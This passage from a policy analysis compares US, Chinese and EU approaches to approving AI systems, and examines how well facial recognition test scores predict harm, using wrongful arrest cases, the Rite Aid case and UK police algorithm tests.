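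| | Who tests the model | What the developer needs before release | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US practice since June 2026 | The government, with classified NSA benchmarks | Formally nothing | In practice, by request or through export controls |
| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | The Energy Department | Participation in testing, whatever the result | Only if the developer doesn't take part |
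| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval | Yes, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Compliance with government safety standards | Yes, by order of the Commerce Secretary |

MONITOR and SAFE differ most in what happens when officials do nothing. If the agency is short of staff or undecided, a developer under MONITOR has to wait. Under SAFE, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the Secretary has to act to stop a model that meets the standards, so an overworked agency might let a dangerous one through. MONITOR's default is better for someone who fears an irreversible disaster, and SAFE's for someone who mainly fears bureaucratic delay.

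SAFE goes further than MONITOR in other ways. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, limit how fast a company's models improve. This limit would restrict the company's research as a whole and has little to do with whether any one model passes a test.

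SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. Eighteen months before the draft came out, no American state had a frontier AI law in force. Neither bill would override stronger state laws, and Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act, as revised, wouldn't either. Her bill would let the government block models but sets no binding safety standards.

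### China's question banks

China already requires many public AI services to pass numerical tests. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Under these rules, a company must register any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people before offering it to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

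The national cybersecurity standards committee published the test in February 2024, in a technical document called *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document tells a company to assess its own service or hire someone to do it, and to use these question banks:

| Test | Size of the bank | Requirement |
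|---|---|---|
| Does the service give acceptable answers? | At least 2,000 questions, with at least 1,000 drawn at random for each check | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Does it refuse questions it should refuse? | At least 500 questions | Refuses at least 95 percent |
| Does it answer questions it should answer? | At least 500 questions | Refuses no more than 5 percent |

A company could pass the first refusal test by making its chatbot refuse nearly everything, just as a face recognition company could avoid false matches by setting a very high match threshold. The second test prevents this by limiting wrong refusals to 5 percent. With 500 questions in each bank, a service must refuse at least 475 of the forbidden questions and no more than 25 of the legitimate ones.

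The 90 percent mark is looser. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. A service that would give acceptable answers to 89 percent of all possible questions of this kind should fail, but on a random sample of 1,000 it would pass by luck about one time in six.

The test also shows how much a pass depends on what the government wants to measure. The document lists 31 risks, and the first group concerns violations of "core socialist values", including content that threatens the state. Others include discrimination and infringement of people's rights. Most of the risks concern what a chatbot writes, which a reviewer can judge by reading its answers. A service could therefore score very well on the test even if it were also excellent at breaking into computers.

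China's experience is good evidence that a government can run a numerical approval system for hundreds of services and that companies will build products to meet its requirements, but weak evidence that such a system can control the dangers that worry American legislators. It also gives critics of approval a reason for concern, because the same procedure checks models for both discrimination and political dissent.

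### Delay and smaller companies

The American cases so far suggest that approval can be quick, although many developers object that it takes too long. OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited release and clearance for a broad one. But that was one company with a famous product and the government's full attention. The wait could be much longer if a dozen developers applied in the same month, or if officials wanted to test more than hacking ability.

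Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much damage a dangerous release would do and how often testers would catch one. Suppose a month's wait costs the developer and its customers $600 million, a dangerous release would do $50 billion of damage, and testers catch half of all dangerous models. Review then pays for itself if more than 2.4 percent of models are dangerous, because 0.024 × 0.5 × $50 billion is $600 million. If testers catch only one dangerous model in ten, that threshold rises to 12 percent. If a dangerous release would do only $1 billion of damage, a month's review would cost more than it saved even if every model were dangerous.

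These figures are invented, but they show why people who agree that testing is valuable can disagree about compulsory approval. The case for requiring approval for every frontier model depends on the risk of rare, very large disasters and on tests that catch a good share of them. For smaller harms, releasing a model and fixing what goes wrong usually costs less.

A limited release can reduce what is lost by waiting, because trusted partners can use the model in the meantime. When the worry is hacking, companies that protect important software can use it to find and fix their own weaknesses before criminals get the same tool. The difficulty is that somebody has to choose the partners.

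Critics also suspect that approval protects the leading companies. Altman asked for licences in 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead of its competitors, and a month's wait hurts a start-up with one product more than it hurts Google. A bill on extreme AI risks introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2024 stated that new requirements should not "bar new entrants". The usual answer is to require approval only above a high compute threshold, a category rule that exempts nearly every small company. The threshold doesn't help a young company that wants to compete at the frontier, which is the kind of company an established developer would most like to slow down.

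In 2026, at least one large developer seemed more interested in weak rules than in high barriers. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates protested.

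### Political discretion and the missing pass mark

The Center for American Progress worries most about favouritism. If nobody outside the government knows the rules, the administration could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other. It could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. Both cases are hypothetical, and the centre has no evidence that either has happened.

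It does have evidence of hostility between the administration and Anthropic. Since February 2026 the Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic in court over the department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". The Commerce Department imposed its controls on Fable and Mythos during that dispute, so outsiders can't tell whether officials were responding to the models or punishing the company. The centre itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have taken it too.

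A category rule is harder to bend in favour of a friendly company. An official can't change the number of operations the company used in training, but an official with a secret test and no fixed standard can reach almost any result. Supporters of approval reply that Congress can limit this discretion by requiring published criteria, written reasons and access to the courts. The centre agrees with much of this. It wants Congress to give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, as long as courts can review the decision and Congress can overturn it. It objects to approval by presidential discretion but would accept a version that Congress had written into law.

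Published criteria would still need a threshold for how dangerous is too dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, objected that the framework relied on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. SAFE would have the government set the standards, so the officials writing them would have to solve this problem instead of Congress.

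Officials could compare each new model with those already on sale and approve it if it adds little danger, so they wouldn't have to choose an absolute level of acceptable danger. This is easier to judge, and it seems fair to a company whose competitor already offers something similar. But no single step looks large enough to refuse, a weakness Hartzog and colleagues also saw in reviewing facial recognition one use at a time. If officials accept any model up to 10 percent more dangerous than the last, ten approvals in a row could allow a model about 2.6 times as dangerous as the one they started with.

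## How the EU AI Act combines categories with assessment of each system

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, uses categories and tests in sequence, whereas American lawmakers mostly treat them as rival ways to regulate AI systems. Under the Act, a category determines which systems need examining, and each of those systems is then assessed before it goes on sale. The Act also bans a few practices outright, but these bans mostly cover particular uses of AI, whereas San Francisco banned its departments from using a whole technology.

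The EU AI Act uses a list of risky uses to decide which systems need assessment. Officials can therefore ignore spell checkers and navigation tools, which Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives as examples of software with minimal risk, and still reject bad recruitment software. Assessing every system would waste most of a regulator's time on minimal-risk software. If the regulator relied on categories alone, it would have to treat the best recruitment software and the worst alike. The drawback of combining the two is that lawmakers have to get both the list and the assessment right, because a mistake in either can let a harmful system through.

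### Facial recognition under the Act

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, shows how the Act separates uses that San Francisco's ordinance grouped together.

Unlocking a phone is neither banned nor high-risk. The Act distinguishes identification, which is one-to-many matching, from verification, which is one-to-one, and its list of high-risk uses leaves out systems that only verify. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages that open EU laws), as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, mentions unlocking a device and getting into a building. City staff in Europe can therefore carry iPhones without an amendment like San Francisco's.

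Searching recorded images to identify a person without their active involvement is a high-risk use. Police searching for a suspect or a convicted person need approval from a court or similar authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They may never run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but national law can exempt police from this requirement.

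A large exception to the approval rule lets police make the first identification of a possible suspect without approval if they rely on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The exception would usually cover a detective who compares a still from a shop camera with a mugshot database to identify someone. In this kind of search, the software can wrongly suggest an innocent person. The main remaining protection is that police may not take a decision that harms someone legally based on the match alone.

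The Act bans police from identifying people in real time in places open to the public, except for three purposes. The first is to look for missing people or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to life or safety. The third is to look for someone suspected of a crime on a list that includes murder, rape, armed robbery and environmental crime, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

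These exceptions exist only in countries that pass a law allowing them. Police there must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete the results if it is refused. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for.

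These rules are much tighter than current British practice. An EU force couldn't use live cameras to stop registered sex offenders, as British police did at the Notting Hill Carnival, unless it suspected them of a listed crime. But the exceptions don't answer Selinger and Hartzog's objection to surveillance, because police looking for one kidnapper still have to scan everybody who walks past the cameras.

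The ban on live identification covers only law enforcement. If a shop uses live identification on its customers, the system is high-risk under the Act, and the shop also needs an exception to the EU's general prohibition on processing biometric data. According to another recital in DATUREX's copy, national data protection authorities have already prohibited some uses of this kind.

The Act also bans anyone from building a face database by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. Clearview AI built its database this way, and Virginia's accuracy test didn't keep it out. A category rule like this one can stop a company however well its software performs.

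| Use of facial recognition | Status under the AI Act | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone, or checking a traveller against their own passport | Neither banned nor high-risk | None specific to high-risk systems |
| Police search of recorded images | High-risk | Assessment of the system, and approval for many searches |
| Live identification by a shop | High-risk | Assessment of the system, and an exception in data protection law |
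| Live identification by police in public | Banned, with three exceptions | A national law, and approval for each use |
| Untargeted scraping of faces for a database | Banned | No exceptions |

### How a provider can leave the high-risk list

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. A system with one of these uses is high-risk by default. But under Article 6(3), its provider, the organisation that puts it on the market under its own name, can conclude that it is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

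The provider can exempt a system in a listed high-risk category if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepares for an assessment. The exemption is never available if the system profiles people, which roughly means using their personal data to evaluate them. Software that files job applications by department could probably qualify, but software that ranks the applicants couldn't, because it evaluates them.

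Nobody outside the company has to agree with its conclusion. The company must write down its reasoning before selling the system, show it to national authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database with a short summary of that reasoning. In 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed amendments to the Act that would have dropped the registration requirement. According to the law firm Cooley, Parliament and the member states refused and kept a simplified version.

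Without registration, regulators might never learn that an exempted system exists, so they wouldn't know to ask for the reasoning. Registration is less useful for police and border systems, because their entries go into a non-public part of the database and leave out both the exemption the provider relied on and the grounds for it. A regulator who wants to know why a police tool was exempted from the high-risk rules has to request the file.

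The Commission can change the list without new legislation. It can add a use within the eight areas if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. It can also remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk and change the conditions for exemption. Adding a use outside the eight areas would require new legislation.

### Who checks a high-risk system

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records and design their systems so that people can oversee them. They must use a conformity assessment to show that each system meets these requirements. In seven of the eight areas, including recruitment and education, the provider carries out this assessment alone.

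Biometric systems have stricter rules. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has officially recognised, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a national authority. The notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. If the customer is a police force or an immigration authority, a government regulator does this instead.

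Most of those standards don't exist yet, so a company selling face search software would currently have to use an outside assessor. Once the standards are ready, the company will be able to assess the software itself, even if it sells to police. Finishing the standards could therefore make the checks on facial recognition less independent. Recruitment software has never required an outside check, and the standards will give its providers clearer criteria for assessing it themselves.

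AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, goes through the procedure EU law already requires for the product. It is high-risk if that law requires an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. Manufacturers can therefore check the AI along with the rest of the product, without hiring a second assessor.

### An accuracy duty without a number

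The AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" for the system's purpose but gives no figure, whereas Virginia required a 98 percent true positive rate. The provider chooses the metrics and thresholds in advance, tests the system against them before sale, and declares the resulting accuracy in the instructions. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how well the system works for particular groups of people.

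It would be hard to set a single accuracy figure in a law that covers exam marking, credit scoring and face recognition, and even within face recognition the acceptable false match rate depends on the use. The EU also avoided Virginia's mistake of setting a figure only for the share of correct matches by leaving the figure open.

But the provider in effect sets its own pass mark. One company could sell police a search tool with a false match rate of one in 1,000, and another could sell one with a rate of one in 1,000,000. Both could declare their rates honestly and call them appropriate, although the first tool would return wrong people in almost every search of a large database. An outside assessor might reject the first tool, but the Act gives the assessor no required rate to cite, and the company could appeal.

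The Commission must encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement, and the harmonised standards may eventually make "appropriate" more precise. A standard for computer vision, the field that includes face recognition, had finished its public consultation by July 2026 and was waiting for revisions. Until such standards are final, the accuracy duty mainly gives buyers information they can compare, which is more useful to a police force that understands false match rates.

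### General-purpose models and the 10^25 line

General-purpose models have separate rules because nobody can list all their uses in advance. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold works as a filter of the kind Heim and Koessler proposed.

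A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines let it base this argument on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The developer must supply the evidence, and the stricter rules apply if the Commission finds it too weak.

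The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to the stricter rules, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, including the model's size, training data, compute, types of input and output, test results and number of users. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer can later ask the Commission to reconsider.

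DeepSeek's R1 shows why this power is useful, because the model it was built on was trained with only about a third of the threshold compute. To cover R1 by compute alone, the Commission would have had to lower the threshold by two-thirds and examine many weaker models too. The user count may not help much with R1, since people can download the model without registering, so the Commission would probably have to rely on test results.

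Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks.

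The compute threshold is legally easy to change because the Commission can raise or lower it without a new law. The FRONTIER Act would let American officials only raise theirs. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who often warns about AI risks, also supported a revision.

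The Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to changing it and that tens of models would probably cross it within months. The July 2026 amendments left the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission doesn't appear to have changed it since.

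The delay matters because the number stays fixed while the definition of systemic risk changes with the technology. The Act compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time, so a model that would have counted as highly capable in 2023 may now be ordinary. Its developer has a good argument for exemption but still has to make it, and the Commission has to check it. Exemptions meant for unusual cases could therefore become routine.

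Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 operations would remove much of this work and match the American state laws. The hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model, at just under 10^26, would then fall below both the European and American thresholds. But efficient models like R1 would be even further below the European threshold than they are now, so Europe would depend more on the Commission's willingness to designate them individually.

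### The Digital Omnibus and the missing standards

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed them. The European Parliament adopted the final version on 16 June 2026 in its resolution *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the amendments took effect on 27 July.

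| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans, including the one on live facial recognition by police | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment or face search software | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

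Missing technical standards were a main reason for the postponement. The Act's requirements are broad. For example, it requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" without specifying which test to run. Harmonised standards are supposed to translate such phrases into procedures. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has officially recognised, regulators must presume that its system meets the matching requirement. Had the requirements taken effect without the standards, companies would have had to guess how to comply, and biometric providers would all have needed an outside assessor at the same time.

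European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes how the standards were delayed. The Commission requested them from Europe's two main standards bodies in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, after the original starting date for the rules. Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and record-keeping went to public consultation only in the summer of 2026.

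When the standards bodies miss a deadline, the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" instead of waiting. These have the same legal effect as the standards. The Commission may write them only if it doesn't expect a recognised standard within a reasonable time, which was hard to claim while drafts were already circulating. Specifications would also have taken time to write, so they could have shortened a delay but might not have avoided it.

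For police searches, the delay can last well beyond the new date. If a police force buys a face search system before December 2027, the system and its users have until August 2030 to comply, unless the provider significantly changes the design. The requirement to get a court's approval for searches made after the event is in the same part of the Act, so it is delayed too. The ban on live identification already applies, so the EU's category rules for facial recognition took effect years before its assessment of individual systems will.

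The Omnibus also tightened the law by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it designs a system for that purpose, or if its system lacks adequate safeguards and can foreseeably produce such images without much modification. Because a general image generator can stay on sale only if it has adequate safeguards, regulators have to examine individual systems even to enforce a ban.

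### Too many systems or too little checking

Some critics think the high-risk categories cover too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticizes overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and calls the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real. The European Commission's list of high-risk biometric uses gives her some support, because it includes software that finds public figures in a broadcaster's video archive. That puts the software in the same category as software a detective uses to look for a suspect.

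Defenders of the Act can answer that systems in the same category don't face the same test, because the requirements depend on each system's purpose. The archive tool can make more mistakes than the police tool and still have an appropriate level of accuracy. But its provider must produce the documentation, go through an assessment and register the system, and those costs burden small companies most.

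Raposo's criticism of the Omnibus is fair for stand-alone systems, which mostly got more time to meet the same requirements. It is less fair for manufacturers, because the amendments moved machinery out of most of the Act's high-risk rules and into machinery safety law. AI that only assists users or improves performance also no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger somebody.

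The opposite complaint is that self-assessment checks too little. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants decides what level of accuracy is appropriate, tests the software, declares that it complies and registers it. No outsider has to examine the software before employers start using it. Because the company wants to sell the software, it has a reason to judge borderline results generously. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects may never find out.

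The main reply is that the company takes legal responsibility for its declaration and must keep its technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years. Regulators can also demand corrections after a system is on sale. Outside assessment of every listed system would need many more qualified assessors and add to the burden that Raposo already considers excessive. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without new legislation, but it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether enough notified bodies are available.

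Checking afterwards works only if authorities review providers' decisions. In October, Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement, and in November civil society groups urged EU leaders to support enforcing the Act in full. Nobody can yet measure how often providers misjudge their own systems, because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027. After that, regulators could read the files for a random sample of the systems that providers have exempted under Article 6(3) and count how many should have been classed as high-risk.

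## Whether a test score predicts harm in use

Testing costs money, delays products and gives officials power over companies. System-by-system approval is worth these drawbacks only if systems with better scores do less harm in use. Supporters think they usually do. Critics point out that testers of facial recognition work mostly with good photographs and know the right answers, whereas a detective may have one blurry still and want to identify the person in it. This dispute is separate from whether accurate surveillance is itself harmful, since even people who care only about mistakes disagree about how well scores predict them.

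### Wrongful arrests

The Federation of American Scientists' count of at least nine wrongful arrests in the US by March 2026 is now out of date. Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has represented several of the people arrested, named fourteen in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the count at fifteen by 10 June. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a case that isn't on the ACLU's lists, which brings the total to at least sixteen. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank.

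The Federation of American Scientists reports that New York City police made 2,878 arrests with facial recognition in their first five years of using it. Sixteen is a small number by comparison, but it is a minimum, because suspects often don't learn that software identified them. In one of the fourteen cases, Maryland police didn't tell the court that the name had come from a facial recognition search. Nobody knows how many innocent people pleaded guilty or had their charges dropped without finding out that police had used the software.

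In the cases we know about, the software, the photo, the match threshold and the people who acted on the match all contributed to the harm. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) and the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) give enough detail to separate these factors, though both present the plaintiff's side.

| | Robert Dillon, Florida, arrested 2024 | Robert Williams, Detroit, arrested 2020 |
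|---|---|---|
| Software | Returned an innocent man from a database of more than 38 million images | Matched an expired driver's licence photo of Williams, but not his current one |
| Photo | Apparently a phone picture of a screen showing security footage, with the face turned away and partly in shadow | A dark, low-resolution still of a man in a baseball cap, filmed from above |
| Threshold or score | Police reported a "93% match" | Police received no score and didn't ask for one |
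| People | An officer left out evidence in Dillon's favour when he applied for a warrant | Detectives showed a line-up to a security contractor who had only watched the video |

Jacksonville Beach police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's. The restaurant's manager told them the suspect was a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. Licence plate readers in the county hadn't recorded either of Dillon's vehicles on the day of the incident or the day before or after. Dillon told the officer by phone that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The judge who signed the warrant read about the 93 percent match but, according to the lawsuit, not about any of this evidence.

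Police tried to confirm the match by showing the manager a photo line-up, and she picked Dillon. But a line-up is a poor check on facial recognition. When the software wrongly picks an innocent man, it does so because he looks like the culprit. Police then add photos of other people who look like him. He is likely to resemble the culprit more than anyone else in the line-up, so an honest witness will tend to pick him. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such line-ups.

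### Would a pass mark have helped?

A pass mark would have kept the weakest software away from the police, but it probably wouldn't have fixed the problems with the photographs. If the culprit isn't in the database and the software lists the most similar faces, even the best available software will list innocent people. More accurate software might find a closer lookalike, which would make the line-up more misleading. A match threshold helps only if it is strict enough, and a threshold of 90 on the scale the Florida police were reading would still have included Dillon.

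A pass mark for police software wouldn't have applied in the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail. Yu and Wessler report that a bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraud suspect to a list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through facial recognition software and replied with Williams's name. The Maryland detectives who sought her arrest hadn't run the search and weren't told who had.

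Rules about how police use a match address these failures more directly. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams bars officers from arresting anyone based on facial recognition alone, and from holding a line-up unless independent evidence links the suspect to the crime, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. In the Kentucky case, the judge refused to dismiss the suit and wrote that police may not arrest someone on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

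Written policies aren't enough. Police in Jacksonville Beach and Detroit had already told officers in writing to treat a match only as a lead. Human review also has limits. The Federation of American Scientists notes that software is often more accurate than people and makes its mistakes on hard cases, where a reviewer may be unable to correct them.

Supporters of testing can fairly reply that each of these cases began with a false match. Without it, the Florida police would have had no reason to suspect a crab fisherman at the other end of the state. Software that returns fewer wrong names gives careless officers fewer chances to harm an innocent person. So the score matters, but these cases suggest that it matters less than the photo and the police work that followed.

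### Rite Aid

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its American shops from at least 2012 until 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued the company over this practice in 2023.

According to the FTC, Rite Aid never asked its first supplier whether anyone had tested the software for accuracy, and the supplier's terms disclaimed any responsibility for false identifications. Staff uploaded poor photos to the watchlist, including screenshots and pictures taken on their phones, and managers told them to add as many people as possible. The watchlist grew to tens of thousands of people. The FTC's summary of the case doesn't give a match threshold, so we can't tell from it how many false alerts a stricter setting would have prevented.

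For most people on the watchlist, the alert included instructions for employees to approach the customer, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The Federation of American Scientists says that Rite Aid used the system mainly in areas with disproportionately non-white populations, and that staff searched an eleven-year-old girl after a false match.

Rite Aid could have discovered the problem from its own alerts, without a laboratory test. In one five-day period, the system sent more than 900 alerts for a single photo, from more than 130 shops between New York and Seattle. Staff in the Bronx uploaded another photo that produced over 1,000 alerts in a few months, 99 percent of them around Los Angeles. Reading the list of alerts would have shown that most were false, but Rite Aid didn't track false matches.

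The FTC's proposed settlement would ban Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. After that, the company would need proof that a system is accurate before using it and would have to shut it down if its errors were putting customers at risk. A test before purchase might have exposed inaccurate software, but if the errors came from a bad watchlist, only monitoring would have caught them.

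### The British tests

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the facial recognition software that British police use to search the Police National Database, a shared collection of police records (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). The results for the software, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product, depended heavily on the match threshold.

The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, recruited from actors' agencies and the police cadets. It put one photo of each volunteer in a gallery of about 180,000 custody photos, divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who weren't.

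With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery. The next table shows how its hits and wrong matches changed when the laboratory set a threshold.

| Threshold | Right person found, all groups | Right person found, Black men | Wrong person returned, white people | Wrong person returned, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
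| 0.90 | 91.9% | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 95.3% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

The last two columns cover searches for people who weren't in the gallery. At a threshold of 0.90, the software never returned a wrong person, but it missed more Black people than white or Asian people. At 0.80, the gap in misses almost disappeared, but searches for Black women who weren't in the gallery returned a wrong person about one time in ten. An official could call the same software fair or unfair depending on the threshold and which error they looked at. A certificate that names the software but not the threshold would give the public very little information.

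The test included only 60 Black women, so its figure of 9.9 percent could easily be off by five points in either direction. The figure for white people is based on almost no errors, so a precise ratio between the two would be unreliable.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that at the setting police used, the software found the right person in over 99 percent of searches. The laboratory's results show that rate only at thresholds of roughly 0.80 or lower, where the gaps in wrong matches appear. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. This is a serious problem for approval by test, because the laboratory can measure the trade-off correctly and the police can still choose the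 setting that produces more names.

The Home Office answers that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both review every match, and that matches count as intelligence, not evidence. It has bought a new algorithm that it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups, and has asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the old one.

The British results for live cameras look better. The laboratory tested Corsight's Apollo 4 at three thresholds, and Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant differences between groups at the two stricter ones. But a small test can miss a real difference. In the Cognitec test, the laboratory judged the gaps at the 0.85 threshold too small to assess, although 1.2 percent of searches for Black women returned a wrong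 person and no searches for white people did.

### From the laboratory to the database

The British laboratory set out to test the software as police would use it, but its test conditions were still easier than those police face. Most of the photos were sharp and showed the person facing the camera, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Police usually search with images from security cameras, doorbells, phones and social media.

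The real gallery is also about a hundred times larger than the test gallery, with around 19 million custody photos that police can search. At 0.80, 2.7 percent of searches overall returned a wrong person from 180,000 photos. NIST's formula for large galleries suggests that about 94 percent would do so from 19 million. At 0.85, the rate would rise from 0.2 percent to about 19 percent. These are rough estimates rather than forecasts, because the formula treats every comparison as independent and the real database has a different mix of people. But they show that a small error rate in a test can become a large one in use without any change to the software.

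Who gets wrongly matched also depends on whom police search for. The laboratory calculated who would appear as the top wrong match at a threshold of 0.70. If police searched equally often for each of the six groups, Black women would make up 37 percent of those wrong matches. If searches followed arrest numbers, they would make up 9 percent. The laboratory concluded that the choice of search photos can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does. But Black women made up only about 1 percent of the arrests in that calculation, so their share of the wrong matches would still be about nine times their share of arrests.

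### How many alerts are right

Live facial recognition adds another difficulty, because almost no one who walks past the camera is on the watchlist. Suppose 50,000 people pass a police camera in a day and 10 of them are on the watchlist. Suppose also that the software detects 90 percent of the people on the watchlist and gives one false alert for every 1,000 other faces.

Even with an error rate of one in 1,000, the system will correctly flag 9 wanted people and wrongly flag about 50 others. Only about 15 percent of its alerts are right, so an officer who trusted every alert would stop the wrong person more than five times out of six.

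If a better product or a stricter threshold cut false alerts to a tenth without missing more wanted people, there would be 9 correct alerts and about 5 false ones, so about 64 percent would be right. Raising the detection rate from 90 to 100 percent instead would produce 10 correct alerts and 50 false ones, so only 17 percent would be right. A pass mark like Virginia's, which set a figure only for true positives, would reward the less useful improvement.

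Police can get the same gain without changing the software. If they put the camera where 100 of the 50,000 passers-by are wanted, the original system gives 90 correct alerts and about 50 false ones, so about 64 percent of alerts are again correct. A laboratory can measure the detection rate and the false alert rate, but only the police know how many wanted people are likely to walk past.

Supporters of testing can use this arithmetic too. Anyone who has the two error rates from a test and an estimate of the number of wanted people can predict the number of wrong stops before a camera goes up, instead of guessing.

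### What an evaluation of a frontier model shows

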